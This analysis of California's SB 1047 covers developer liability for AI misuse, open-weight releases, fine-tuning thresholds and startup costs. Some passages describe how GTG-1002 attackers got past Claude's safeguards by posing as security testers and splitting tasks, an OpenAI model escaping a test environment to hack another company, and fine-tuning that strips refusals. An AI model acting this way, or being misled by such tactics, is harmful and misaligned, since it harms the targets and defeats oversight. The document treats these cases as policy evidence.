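| Medicines | Prove safety and effectiveness in trials before sale; watch for suspicious orders of addictive drugs | Patients can't judge the danger themselves, and dealers can divert the drugs |
| Explosives | Hold a federal licence; sell only to approved buyers; keep records; store stock securely; report thefts | Misuse is foreseeable and severe, and the maker has no control after the sale |
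| Firearms | Hold a federal licence and mark guns with serial numbers; licensed dealers run background checks | Misuse is foreseeable, but Congress chose to protect the lawful trade from most lawsuits |
| Dangerous pathogens | Register the laboratory; have staff vetted; secure the samples; transfer them only to registered laboratories; report any loss | An escape could kill many people, nobody can recall it, and samples are hard to get elsewhere |

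Foreseeability explains little of this variation, because everyone can foresee car crashes and shootings. Severity explains more, since the strictest controls apply to products that one person could use to kill a great many others.

When a maker's duties apply depends partly on how much control it has after the sale. An explosives maker can't get its product back from a bomber, so the law focuses on who may buy it. Car and aircraft makers can still reach their customers, so they have to keep fixing faults for years.

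The remaining factor is whether a criminal could easily use something else. Restricting one company's motors would not stop a bomb-maker, who would buy another company's, but there may be no substitute for a laboratory's sample of a rare virus.

The law on cars is the mildest case in the table, apart from the special treatment of guns, but it still places some duties on makers because of other people's crimes. Federal standards have long required locks that make a car harder to steal, partly because thieves crash so often. But Ramakrishnan notes that car dealers don't have to check whether a buyer has a valid driving licence.

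Gun makers, who seem to be the best precedent for Ng's position, are protected by a special statute. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which Congress passed in 2005, blocks most civil suits against makers and sellers over crimes committed with their guns. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2025 when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson. Gun makers had won many such cases under ordinary tort law before 2005, but California had already specified in its general negligence statute that the design and marketing of firearms are not exempt from ordinary care. The federal act overrides that provision in most cases. AI developers had no comparable statute in 2024, so Ng was in effect asking California to treat them as if they did.

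A frontier model's place in the table depends on what it can do. A model that only repeats what is in libraries resembles the motor, while one that could guide an amateur through making a weapon would have more in common with explosives or pathogens. Supporters tended to overlook a limit of the comparison with explosives. Everyone knows dynamite explodes, but legislators in 2024 did not know that any AI model was comparably dangerous, and the evidence on whether models help people make biological weapons is still thin. This is a good reason to require testing before imposing anything like the controls on pathogens, and SB 1047 largely followed that order.

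### When a crime comes between the developer and the victim

A developer sued over somebody else's attack would probably argue that the attacker's crime was a "superseding cause", a later act so independent of the developer's carelessness that the developer is no longer responsible. Courts often accept this argument when the crime was hard to foresee, but they reject it when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of such a crime. For example, a locksmith who fits a broken lock can still be liable when a burglar gets in.

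Two California Supreme Court decisions from the 1950s show when an owner may be responsible for harm caused by someone who uses their vehicle without permission. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her key in her car, and a thief took the car and hit a motorcyclist. The court held that she was not liable for the thief's driving. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a construction company left a bulldozer unlocked on a hilltop. Some young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it, and let it run downhill, where it injured people and wrecked property. The court held that the owner did owe the victims a duty of care, because bulldozers attract curious people who can't drive them and a runaway one does far more damage than a car.

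The closest precedents for AI misuse come from terrorism cases, in which courts have ruled differently. After the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, victims sued the companies that had made the ammonium nitrate fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1998, holding that the bombers' crime was unforeseeable and was the superseding cause. The fertiliser makers support Ng's argument better than his example of a motor company, because their general-purpose product helped to cause mass casualties and they still were not held liable. But in 2003, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had built cockpit doors too weak to keep out the hijackers of 11 September 2001. He found it foreseeable that hijackers who got into a cockpit might crash the plane. Unlike fertiliser, a cockpit door is designed partly to protect against intruders.

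A developer's safeguards against weapons requests are like the door, since their whole purpose is to stop a criminal. SB 1047 would have made the resemblance closer by requiring developers to take reasonable care against "materially enabling" critical harms, most of which somebody else would have to carry out. A court could hardly have let a developer off because a criminal had done exactly what the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Without the bill, the developer could still have tried the fertiliser makers' defence, but it would have been less likely to succeed as warnings of misuse accumulated.

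### Which help would have counted

Because the California Legislature left "materially enable" undefined, a court would probably have applied California's usual test of causation, under which a cause must be a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The bill then narrowed liability by excluding three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, though another covered model or its derivatives did not count as a source. The second was harm from software to which the model had contributed nothing material, an exclusion close to the rule in *O'Neil*. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model did not cause or materially enable. Because "storage" was on that list, a developer might have had to answer for what thieves did with weights it had failed to secure.

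Suppose a terrorist asks a covered model about a toxic chemical, receives what any university textbook says, and uses it to kill hundreds of people. Under SB 1047, this would not have been a critical harm caused by the model, because the information was public. The developer would not have been liable even if the model had saved the terrorist a week of research. The case is more doubtful if the model explains the textbook repeatedly, until someone who could never have understood it alone can use it. The bill's exemption depended on whether an ordinary person could get the information, and the bill did not address whether that person could understand it. The developer could have argued that the textbook's availability was enough, and the Attorney General could have answered that nobody else was offering the explanation.

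If a model had given step-by-step help that was unavailable elsewhere, the public-information exclusion would not have applied, and the help would very likely have been material. Even then, the developer would have been liable only if it had violated the bill, for example by failing to test for this ability or to add reasonable safeguards. If it had tested carefully and a new kind of jailbreak had still bypassed its safeguards, it would have had a good defence to the claim that it failed to take reasonable care.

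Under the exclusion, if two companies' covered models gave the same dangerous help, neither company could have pointed to the other's model as a public source. That was sensible, because otherwise both would have escaped responsibility. But a model below the thresholds did count as another source. Once a cheap model that anyone could download gave the same help, the information would arguably have become public, and the developers of covered models would have been responsible for less. The bill did not specify whether a court should judge if the information was public at the time of the covered model's release or at the time of the attack.

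If a model itself had broken into a power company's network and caused $500 million of damage, the harm would have fallen within the bill's second category, which covered a model "conducting" a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The public-information exclusion would not have helped the developer, even if every technique the model used was in a published manual, because it applied only to information that a model outputs. The developer's best argument would have been that other software carried out the essential parts of the attack. This might have succeeded if the model had only written the attackers' emails, but not if it had chosen the targets' weak points and exploited them.

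When people carried out a cyberattack themselves, the bill's cyberattack category applied only if the model had provided "precise instructions". Ramakrishnan's programming tutor would therefore have been outside that category even if its pupil had later blacked out a city. The catch-all category of comparable harms might have covered some of these cases, but a court would have had reason not to use it to override a limit the legislature had written into the cyberattack category.

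### The espionage campaign of 2025

A real case is a better test of who can prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

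The attackers got past Claude's training by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

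The attackers were most to blame, but punishing them was not a realistic way to prevent the harm, because a California court can do little to a foreign government's hackers. The targets could have had better defences, as the organisations that kept the attackers out may have had. Of those involved, the people who wrote the ordinary security tools the group relied on most resemble Ng's motor company. They could have done almost nothing, because the tools are free to download and their writers never see who runs them.

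Anthropic, by contrast, ran the model on its own computers, could see the requests and could cut the attackers off. It was more like a company that keeps lending a car to the same driver than one that has sold the car. Under the tort rule of negligent entrustment, someone who lends a dangerous thing to a person they should know is unfit to have it may be liable for the resulting harm. Anthropic had this control only because the model was closed. If the attackers had used downloaded weights, Anthropic would have had no account to ban.

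None of this means that Anthropic was negligent. Real security firms do test their clients' networks, and a model that refused all such work would leave defenders worse off. Each request looked innocent, which supports the view Ng took from Narayanan and Kapoor that safety can't be judged from the model alone. But lying about who is asking was a well-known way to fool models by 2025, and Anthropic improved its detection only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. A jury would need to know what better monitoring would have cost and how much sooner it would have caught the group. The public account also comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the episode as a success for its safeguards.

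SB 1047 would have had a limited effect even if it had covered the model. Anthropic reported no deaths and no damage near $500 million, so the campaign was not a critical harm. The company might have had to notify the Attorney General within 72 hours if the way attackers got around its controls was a "critical failure" that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The bill's required protocol might also have led Anthropic to plan for this kind of misuse earlier, although it already had a team looking for it.

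The campaign does make it harder for any developer to persuade a court that large-scale misuse by sophisticated attackers was unforeseeable. In 2024, a company could dismiss such misuse as speculation. The research catalogue Malpedia now lists 37 group labels of the same kind under a report on AI misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026.

### When the tool acts

Ng's comparison assumes that someone other than the developer turns the technology into an application. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic had built the application itself. Claude Code is a finished product that can run commands and carry out long tasks, so a rule that regulated only applications would still have applied to the company. The larger developers increasingly sell agents like this, which plan and act with little supervision, so they make both the technology and the application.

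An agent also makes more of the decisions that the user used to make. A motor in a bomb provides turning force, while the bomber does all the planning. In the espionage campaign, people set the goals and the AI worked out most of the steps. The more of a crime an agent carries out, the less convincingly its developer can attribute the harm entirely to the user's choices.

Sometimes there is no outside user to blame. Ramakrishnan cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's systems. Nobody had misused the model, and only its developer's employees were operating it. Even Y Combinator's principle that responsibility belongs to whoever abuses the tool gives no reason to excuse the developer in such a case. A 2025 California law, Assembly Bill 316, also prevents defendants in civil suits from avoiding liability by arguing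 that the AI acted autonomously.

The tool comparison still partly holds for agents. Someone who lies to an agent to misuse it is still the main wrongdoer, and a company that builds its own product on a model may know far more about the risks than the model's developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases and then misdiagnoses a patient. He sees no reason to hold the original developer liable unless it had grounds to expect carelessness. A developer's responsibility should depend on what it could have known and done, and a developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can know and do much more than a motor maker can.

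## What the bill would have meant for open-weight models

SB 1047 did not prohibit developers from publishing a model's weights. But a developer that publishes them gives up the ability to monitor and block the model's users, which Anthropic used to find the GTG-1002 hackers and close their accounts. Closed developers could use that ability to meet several of the bill's duties, and critics thought a company without it would have to withhold the weights of its largest models.

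In 2024, the dispute over open-weight models was about future models. In July, Meta released the most powerful open-weight model up to that point, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, the model took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, but Meta's next generation could easily have exceeded it.

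### One release under the enrolled text

Suppose a company plans to spend $150 million training a model with 1.5×10^26 operations and then publish the weights. Under the California Legislature's final text, some of its duties would have applied only to copies it controlled, while others would have extended beyond them. The bill counted even an unmodified download as a "covered model derivative", so a duty limited to derivatives "controlled by the developer" would not have applied to copies on other people's computers.

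| Duty | Did it extend to copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | No, on the natural reading |
| Full shutdown | No |
| Testing for the effects of later modification | Yes |
| Reasonable care over safeguards | Yes |
| Making the model's actions traceable | Yes, "to the extent reasonably possible" |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes, it included the risk from derivatives |
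| Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours | Probably not |

SB 1047 would have required a company to protect a model's weights from theft during training, even if it planned to publish them. Tests might show that the model was too dangerous to release, and withholding it would do little good if someone had already stolen the weights.

Open releases would have differed most from closed ones in testing. The bill required the protocol to describe in detail how the tests assessed "post-training modifications", which it defined to include fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, combining it with other software, and removing its safeguards against misuse. The protocol also had to cover the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous covered model. A company planning to publish its model therefore couldn't have relied on the model's refusals as evidence of safety.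 It would have had to remove the refusals, train the model on dangerous tasks and measure what it could then do.

The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards also covered derivatives of a model, including those held by people with no connection to the developer. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a poor safeguard once its weights are published, because anyone can train the refusals away. A developer could have left dangerous material out of the training data, offered the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, or given the weights only to vetted researchers, though the bill prescribed none of these measures.

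Ben Brooks (2024), then head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open image models, argued in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill demanded the impossible. He objected that nobody can stop people from modifying a file they have downloaded, and he compared the duty to make a model's actions traceable to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. He was right that a developer can't do either of these things, but the bill didn't require them. The cybersecurity duty did not cover downloaded copies, and the tracing duty required only reasonable care, so a developer would not have had to do more than it reasonably could. Brooks also wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, but by the time his article appeared on 23 August, the standard was reasonable care.

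A company that published a model's weights would still have had to reassess its safeguards every year, and the bill set no end date for the annual audit. The company would also have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement for as long as the covered model, or any derivative the company controlled, remained in commercial or public use. A closed developer could have ended that duty by retiring the model, but the publisher of a popular open model can't stop people from using it. The company might have argued that once it took down its own copy, only derivatives outside its control were left, but the bill's text doesn't settle whether that would have ended the duty.

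If someone used a downloaded copy of an open model to cause a critical harm years later, the main question would have been whether the company had taken reasonable care before releasing the model. Nearly all the useful precautions for an open model come before release.

### The dispute over the "kill switch"

Opponents' best-known complaint about open models was about the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and developers that promotes open AI, criticized an early draft in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It read the draft as requiring a developer to halt a model and all its derivatives, which no publisher of weights could do. The draft's limited duty exemption removed this requirement, but the AI Alliance thought few if any models would qualify, because the developer had to rule out dangerous abilities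 that outside experts might add later.

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (May 2024), Wiener wrote that the shutdown requirement applied only while a model remained in its developer's possession, and that this made it easier on open developers than on closed ones. The bill's wording was still open to dispute in August. Andreessen Horowitz read the July text as exempting copies outside the developer's control only if they were derivatives, so the developer would still need to be able to shut down the covered model itself wherever it was.

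The enrolled bill limited its shutdown requirement to covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer," so developers would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. This addressed the objection that developers of open-weight models could not comply.

Lofgren raised a slightly different objection in her August letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, writing that no entrepreneur would build on a model if the developer "could pull the plug at any time". The final definition addresses this concern for open models, because the original developer could not have shut down a copy that a startup ran itself. A startup that uses a closed model already faces that risk, even without such a law. The bill also would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure.

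The bill could still have affected a startup running an open model through its rules for companies that rent out computing power. If a customer used enough of that power to train a covered model, the company would have had to be able to shut down the machines on which the customer trained or ran models. Few startups rent that much. Andreessen Horowitz feared that hackers would exploit kill switches the way they exploit back doors in encryption, but the bill did not require anyone to build a kill switch into a model's weights. A developer could have complied by being able to turn off its own servers.

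The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* called this limit a special exemption for open models and pointed out that nobody could shut down an open model if the world ever needed to. That is a reason for more care before release, which is when the bill's testing and safeguard duties applied.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy?

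Most people who download a large model fine-tune it cheaply or not at all. Under the usual reading of the bill, given in Mowshowitz's guide, the original developer would have stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million and exceeded the bill's threshold for computing operations. Responsibility would then have passed to whoever did the fine-tuning. Calvin said that a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no obligations under the bill.

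The enrolled text supports Calvin's half of the usual account. The rest conflicts with the literal wording of the clause on fine-tuned derivatives, because that clause puts its $10 million minimum in the wrong place.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Usual account | Literal text |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or less, fewer than 3×10^25 operations | Original developer responsible | Not a fine-tuned derivative |
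| Above $10 million, fewer than 3×10^25 operations | Original developer responsible | Original developer responsible |
| Above $10 million, at least 3×10^25 operations | Fine-tuner responsible | Fine-tuner responsible |
| $10 million or less, more than 3×10^25 operations | Original developer responsible | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |

If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, $10 million buys about 7×10^24 operations. Read literally, the clause would then cover only fine-tuning that uses between 7×10^24 and 3×10^25 operations, and hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction as much, so the literal text doesn't cover the modification that worried people most.

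Suppose a criminal spends a few hundred dollars removing an open-weight model's refusals and uses the modified copy in an attack. The developer would argue that the copy was not a derivative under the bill. Courts normally follow a law's plain wording, and they have more reason to when the law carries penalties, because a company should be able to tell what it might be fined for.

Among other responses, the Attorney General could have argued that a copy "combined with other software" was also a derivative, whatever the combination cost, and that almost anyone who uses a model runs it inside other software. This argument may be too broad, since it would make the clause on fine-tuning almost redundant.

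The testing duty did not depend on the faulty clause. The protocol had to assess post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, with no minimum cost. A developer that never tested for cheap fine-tuning would have violated the bill even if the resulting copy was not a derivative.

The Attorney General could also have asked the court to correct the mistake. California courts rarely do this, but in *People v. Skinner* (1985) the state's Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in an insanity test that voters had approved, because it found no sign that they had meant to narrow the defence so drastically. The case for a correction here is good. Calvin's overview says the $10 million floor protects people who fine-tune models, and nothing in it suggests that Wiener also meant to free the original developer from responsibility for their copies.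 The literal reading would also, strangely, make the developer responsible for expensive modifications but not for cheap ones, which are easier to foresee. A court would probably have adopted the usual account, though developers might have waited years for the ruling.

Even on that account, the boundary had a weakness. Calvin explains that a person took on obligations only by doing the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. The bill's definition of "person" included a "group of persons acting in concert", so partners could not have avoided the rule by splitting the work. But if three unconnected companies had each spent $9 million fine-tuning the same model in turn, none of them would have become its developer, and the original company would have remained responsible for the model after $27 million of work by others.

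The original developer would have been responsible only for harms that its own work had caused or materially enabled. Calvin says it would not be liable if an attacker turned its safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. That test would be hard to apply to the three companies, because a model that cost $150 million to train nearly always saves its users some work.

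### Would reasonable care have forbidden release?

The critics' argument still holds after all these misreadings are corrected. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards on published weights, and publication can't be undone, so a developer can't do much to reduce the risk from a dangerous ability after publishing a model. A closed developer with the same model can still filter requests and ban users, so a court might find that it took reasonable care and that an open developer did not. The duty would be worded the same for both, but in practice it could forbid only the open release.

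The article in Understanding AI adds that if one plausible interpretation of the law meant millions of dollars in liability, Meta's lawyers would advise it to keep its largest models closed without waiting for a court to rule. Lofgren expected the same response from developers in general.

Smaller companies and researchers would lose out if developers stopped releasing open-weight models. Lofgren noted that smaller companies have access to advanced models only because bigger companies publish them. Researchers use the weights to study how models work inside, which they can't do through a chat window. R Street's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* warned that the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier and hold back this safety research. Howard, who heads the research company Answer.AI, argued in a personal submission, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and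 decrease safety*, that openness lets more experts find a model's faults and that concentrating control in a few companies creates single points of failure.

Some critics weakened this case by overstating it. Howard made Ng's argument about tool-makers, using a word processor as the example instead of a motor. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or distribute open software and models, gave the example of someone using a word processor to write a ransom note, but a ransom note is not a critical harm. The three organisations wrote before the August amendments, which addressed some of their complaints, but Mozilla (2024) was still warning of serious harm to open source after the bill passed.

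Supporters replied that publication would remain legal unless it posed an unreasonable risk. Understanding AI quotes Mowshowitz on companies that might decide not to publish: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." This argument is persuasive for a model that could guide an amateur through making a weapon. The bill was meant to prevent such releases, and excusing developers because they could no longer control the weights would reward them for giving up control.

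The reply is less persuasive for a model that is somewhat useful to criminals and very useful to everyone else. Suppose publishing the weights, instead of only offering access through a website, would be worth $1 billion to the public and raise the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 2 percentage points. The expected harm is $200 million, so publication does more good than harm. But the company might lose very little by keeping the weights private. If a court compared the $200 million only with the company's cost of withholding them, it would call publication unreasonable.

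Understanding AI found it unclear whether developers could defend themselves by pointing to the benefits of releasing a model. Mowshowitz thought that reasonable care "absolutely does balance costs versus benefits", and ordinary negligence law supports him. However, the bill listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, and none of them mentioned the benefits of a release. A court could still have considered those benefits, but if the bill had told it to, cautious lawyers would have had much less reason to advise against publishing.

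### Marginal risk

Both sides appealed to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had applied this idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), using a six-step method. An analyst describes a specific threat, assesses how serious it is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed existing research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk.

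Lofgren cited their paper against the bill to show that evidence of danger was scarce. Wiener's open letter cited frameworks by "Stanford and Princeton researchers" in the bill's favour, because he had tried to write a law that disregarded information a criminal could already find with Google. These uses are compatible, because a lack of evidence counts against banning open releases but is also a reason to require developers to look for evidence before they publish.

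SB 1047 used an unusual baseline for marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with both closed models and older technology, so publishing a model's weights adds less risk if criminals can already get the same help by tricking a closed chatbot. The bill had an exclusion for public information, but it did not count other covered models as public sources. An open developer therefore could not have used the exclusion by arguing that a rival's closed model already provided the same instructions.

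The bill's rule was stricter than a marginal-risk test, but it would have prevented small increases in risk from accumulating across covered models. If each company compares its model only with the last one released, those increases can add up to a large one without any company exceeding the limit.

Lofgren also cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that had studied open-weight models at President Biden's request. By her summary, the NTIA recommended that the government not restrict access to such models "at this time" but monitor them in case risks emerged. The NTIA judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and it wanted the federal government to collect evidence and be ready to act.

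The NTIA report gives critics good support against the bill's ban on release, which the state could have enforced on uncertain evidence. It gives them much less support against the duties to test models and publish the results, because someone has to produce the evidence the NTIA wanted to monitor. The models the agency could study were also below the bill's threshold.

### How far behind are open models?

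Researchers have since tried to measure how long open models take to match closed ones by counting the months between a closed model first reaching a given score on a set of tests and an open model doing the same. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in November 2024. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average at about three months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months in December 2025. These figures describe general ability, and developers can tune models to do well on public tests, so the lag in dangerous abilities may be longer.

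A short lag between closed and open models complicates both sides' arguments. If an equally capable open model will appear within months anyway, keeping one company's weights private delays access only briefly, which is a reason to allow their release. But a closed developer's filters and account bans then protect the public only until an open model catches up, and after that nobody can withdraw the ability. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network in April 2026. If a lag of four to eight months held for hacking, anyone would be able to download an equally capable model at some point between August and December of that year. Even a short delay has some value because defenders can use it to repair their software. But a legislature can't tell from the length of the lag whether that value exceeds what researchers and small companies lose by waiting.

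Many of the strongest open models now come from China. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Andreessen Horowitz had warned in 2024 that Chinese companies were catching up quickly. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a commentary by a supporter of both the bill and open models, answered that China already required developers to test language models extensively before deployment. But it said the Chinese government worried mainly about public opinion and social stability, so those tests may reveal little about weapons.

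SB 1047 could have done almost nothing about these models, because a California court has little power over a company with no staff or property in the state, and the bill placed no duties on a website that only hosts the weights. The thresholds would also have excluded most of the models, as they would have excluded DeepSeek-V3. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold.

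The Chinese releases are a strong argument against restricting an American model that is no more dangerous than what people can already download. The bill partly allowed for this. Because DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were not covered models, a developer could have cited them as public sources of the same information. It could also have argued that an attacker would have succeeded without its model, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would consider this. The releases are a much weaker argument for publishing the first model with some dangerous ability, because no Chinese substitute exists at that point. American companies would also have had reason to feel unfairly treated, because a Chinese rival could publish a comparable model without any testing.

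### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI has shown that a company can do roughly the testing the bill described and still release a model's weights. Before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biological tasks with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

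The modified model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger for both biology and hacking. The modified model was slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but OpenAI did not think it was a substantial advance over what people could already download. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

The experiment weakens the claim that nobody could comply with a duty to test for later modification and, at least for a model behind the frontier, the claim that such a duty amounts to a ban. It doesn't show how a developer should decide about a model at the frontier, where the tests would be on o3's successors and there would be no safer model to compare them with. OpenAI also chose the tests, ran them and judged the results. Outsiders with new methods may later get more capability out of the same weights.

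OpenAI's voluntary test of gpt-oss-120b is the best example so far of the care that SB 1047 would have demanded before an open release, but the bill would not have covered that model. OpenAI reported that training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to about $4 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

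## Startups, competition and the advantage of large firms

Many of the startups that campaigned against SB 1047 would have struggled to afford even a $4 million training run. More than 140 of the startups that opposed the bill signed a letter that Y Combinator's head of public policy called "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), an edition of Politico's state newsletter. Wiener replied that the bill did not apply to startups.

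Opponents made four separate claims about small companies and often ran them together:

- The bill would regulate startups directly. Andreessen Horowitz argued this, and so did Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology trade body.
- It would hurt startups indirectly, because the models they build on would become scarcer or more expensive. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents startups in policy debates, made this case in a letter to Wiener.
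- Compliance would cost small developers proportionally more and so protect the largest ones. Engine warned of "regulatory moats", and Andreessen Horowitz complained that big companies have "armies of lawyers".
- Developers would leave California. Y Combinator's letter made this claim, and the other three groups repeated it.

### Which young companies would the bill have covered?

The final text of SB 1047, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, placed no duties on people who made derivatives of covered models unless their own fine-tuning passed the thresholds. A startup that connected a covered model to its own customer records, for example, would have created a derivative without becoming a developer. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law, because the definition of "covered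 model derivative" set no minimum for changes other than fine-tuning. The definition did lack a minimum, but derivatives only added to the original developer's duties. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes the firm's related claim about fine-tuning to a misreading of the bill's definition of "developer".

Chamber of Progress complained that the bill burdened "frontier models", which it described as the tools of startups, more than "derivative models", which it said large companies favour. This is nearly the reverse of the truth, since large companies train frontier models and most startups adapt them.

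SB 1047 would have covered a startup only if it spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one. The funding totals that Andreessen Horowitz cited don't show how much startups spent on either, and most startups had not raised $100 million in 2024 anyway. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's national association, reports that more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion that year by early August. That is an average of about $36 million each, or about a third of the $100 million threshold, and the typical startup had raised less because a few huge deals pull the average up.

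Suppose a company spends 60 percent of the money it raises on computing, and half of that goes into the final training run of its best model. The other half pays for experiments, smaller models and serving customers. The company would have to raise about $333 million before it could spend $100 million on that run.

Some young companies operate on this scale. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by an AI policy nonprofit, lists two companies with models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2023: OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, Inflection AI, which was less than two years old. xAI, founded in 2023, trained Grok 4 two years later with enough computing to meet both of SB 1047's tests.

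The startup that the bill would have covered is therefore a lab with hundreds of millions or billions of dollars from investors, little revenue, and a plan to overtake the leaders. Such a company is both a large lab and a startup, although Wiener described the covered companies as "only large labs, not startups". It would have had the same duties as Google. SB 53 places lighter duties on such a company because its heaviest duties apply only above a revenue threshold. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the law defines an affiliate by control, so a large company can't escape those duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

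### What would compliance have cost?

The Future Society's memo estimates the cost of complying with a strict draft of the European Union's AI Act, which required testing, outside evaluation and documentation much as SB 1047 did. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate has three parts:

- €644,000 for five extra staff to test the model for a little over five months;
- €410,000 for external evaluators;
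- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The total is about €1.4 million, or roughly $1.5 million at the exchange rate of the time. The Future Society presented this as 0.07 percent of the investment in such a model, which it put at about €2 billion because it included the purchase of the chips and a year's salaries. For a training run at SB 1047's $100 million floor, $1.5 million is 1.5 percent of the cost, about twenty times the share The Future Society reported.

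The organisation wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to choose the larger denominator, though it was cautious about staffing and used San Francisco salaries. Its estimate also leaves out the likely costs under SB 1047 of protecting the weights against state-backed hackers, repeating the audit every year, taking legal advice and delaying a release.

Other estimates vary even for simpler rules. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025), an American Enterprise Institute researcher who had criticised SB 1047, examined a proposed federal rule that would have required frontier developers to send the government quarterly reports. Officials expected the rule to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. At the $100.61 an hour that California uses for lawyers' wages, each company would pay about $33,500 a year.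 The head of one technology company put the annual cost at between $570,000 and $815,500, up to 24 times as much, and three trade groups also called the official figure too low. Rinehart, who called all such estimates "heroic", then asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year.

No single figure for SB 1047 deserves much weight. The calculations below use $5 million a year as an illustration, with $1.5 million and $20 million as low and high cases.

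### Scarcer or more expensive base models

The effect on prices would have been small. If a developer with $1 billion in annual sales passed the whole $5 million on to its customers, its prices would rise by 0.5 percent. A startup that spends $200,000 a year on access to the model would pay an extra $1,000.

Engine was more worried about the supply of models. Startups benefit when several developers compete on price and quality, and if some gave up on training large models, or never started, the others could raise prices more easily. Open-weight models matter even more to startups. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reports that opponents most feared Meta would close its models, leaving startups that can't afford to train their own with nothing to build on. That fear was overstated, since the bill didn't cover smaller open models and closed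 developers would have kept selling access. But a startup that needs to run a model on its own machines, for example because it handles medical records, can't easily switch to a closed one. The indirect harm to startups therefore depends mostly on whether the duty of reasonable care would have stopped open releases.

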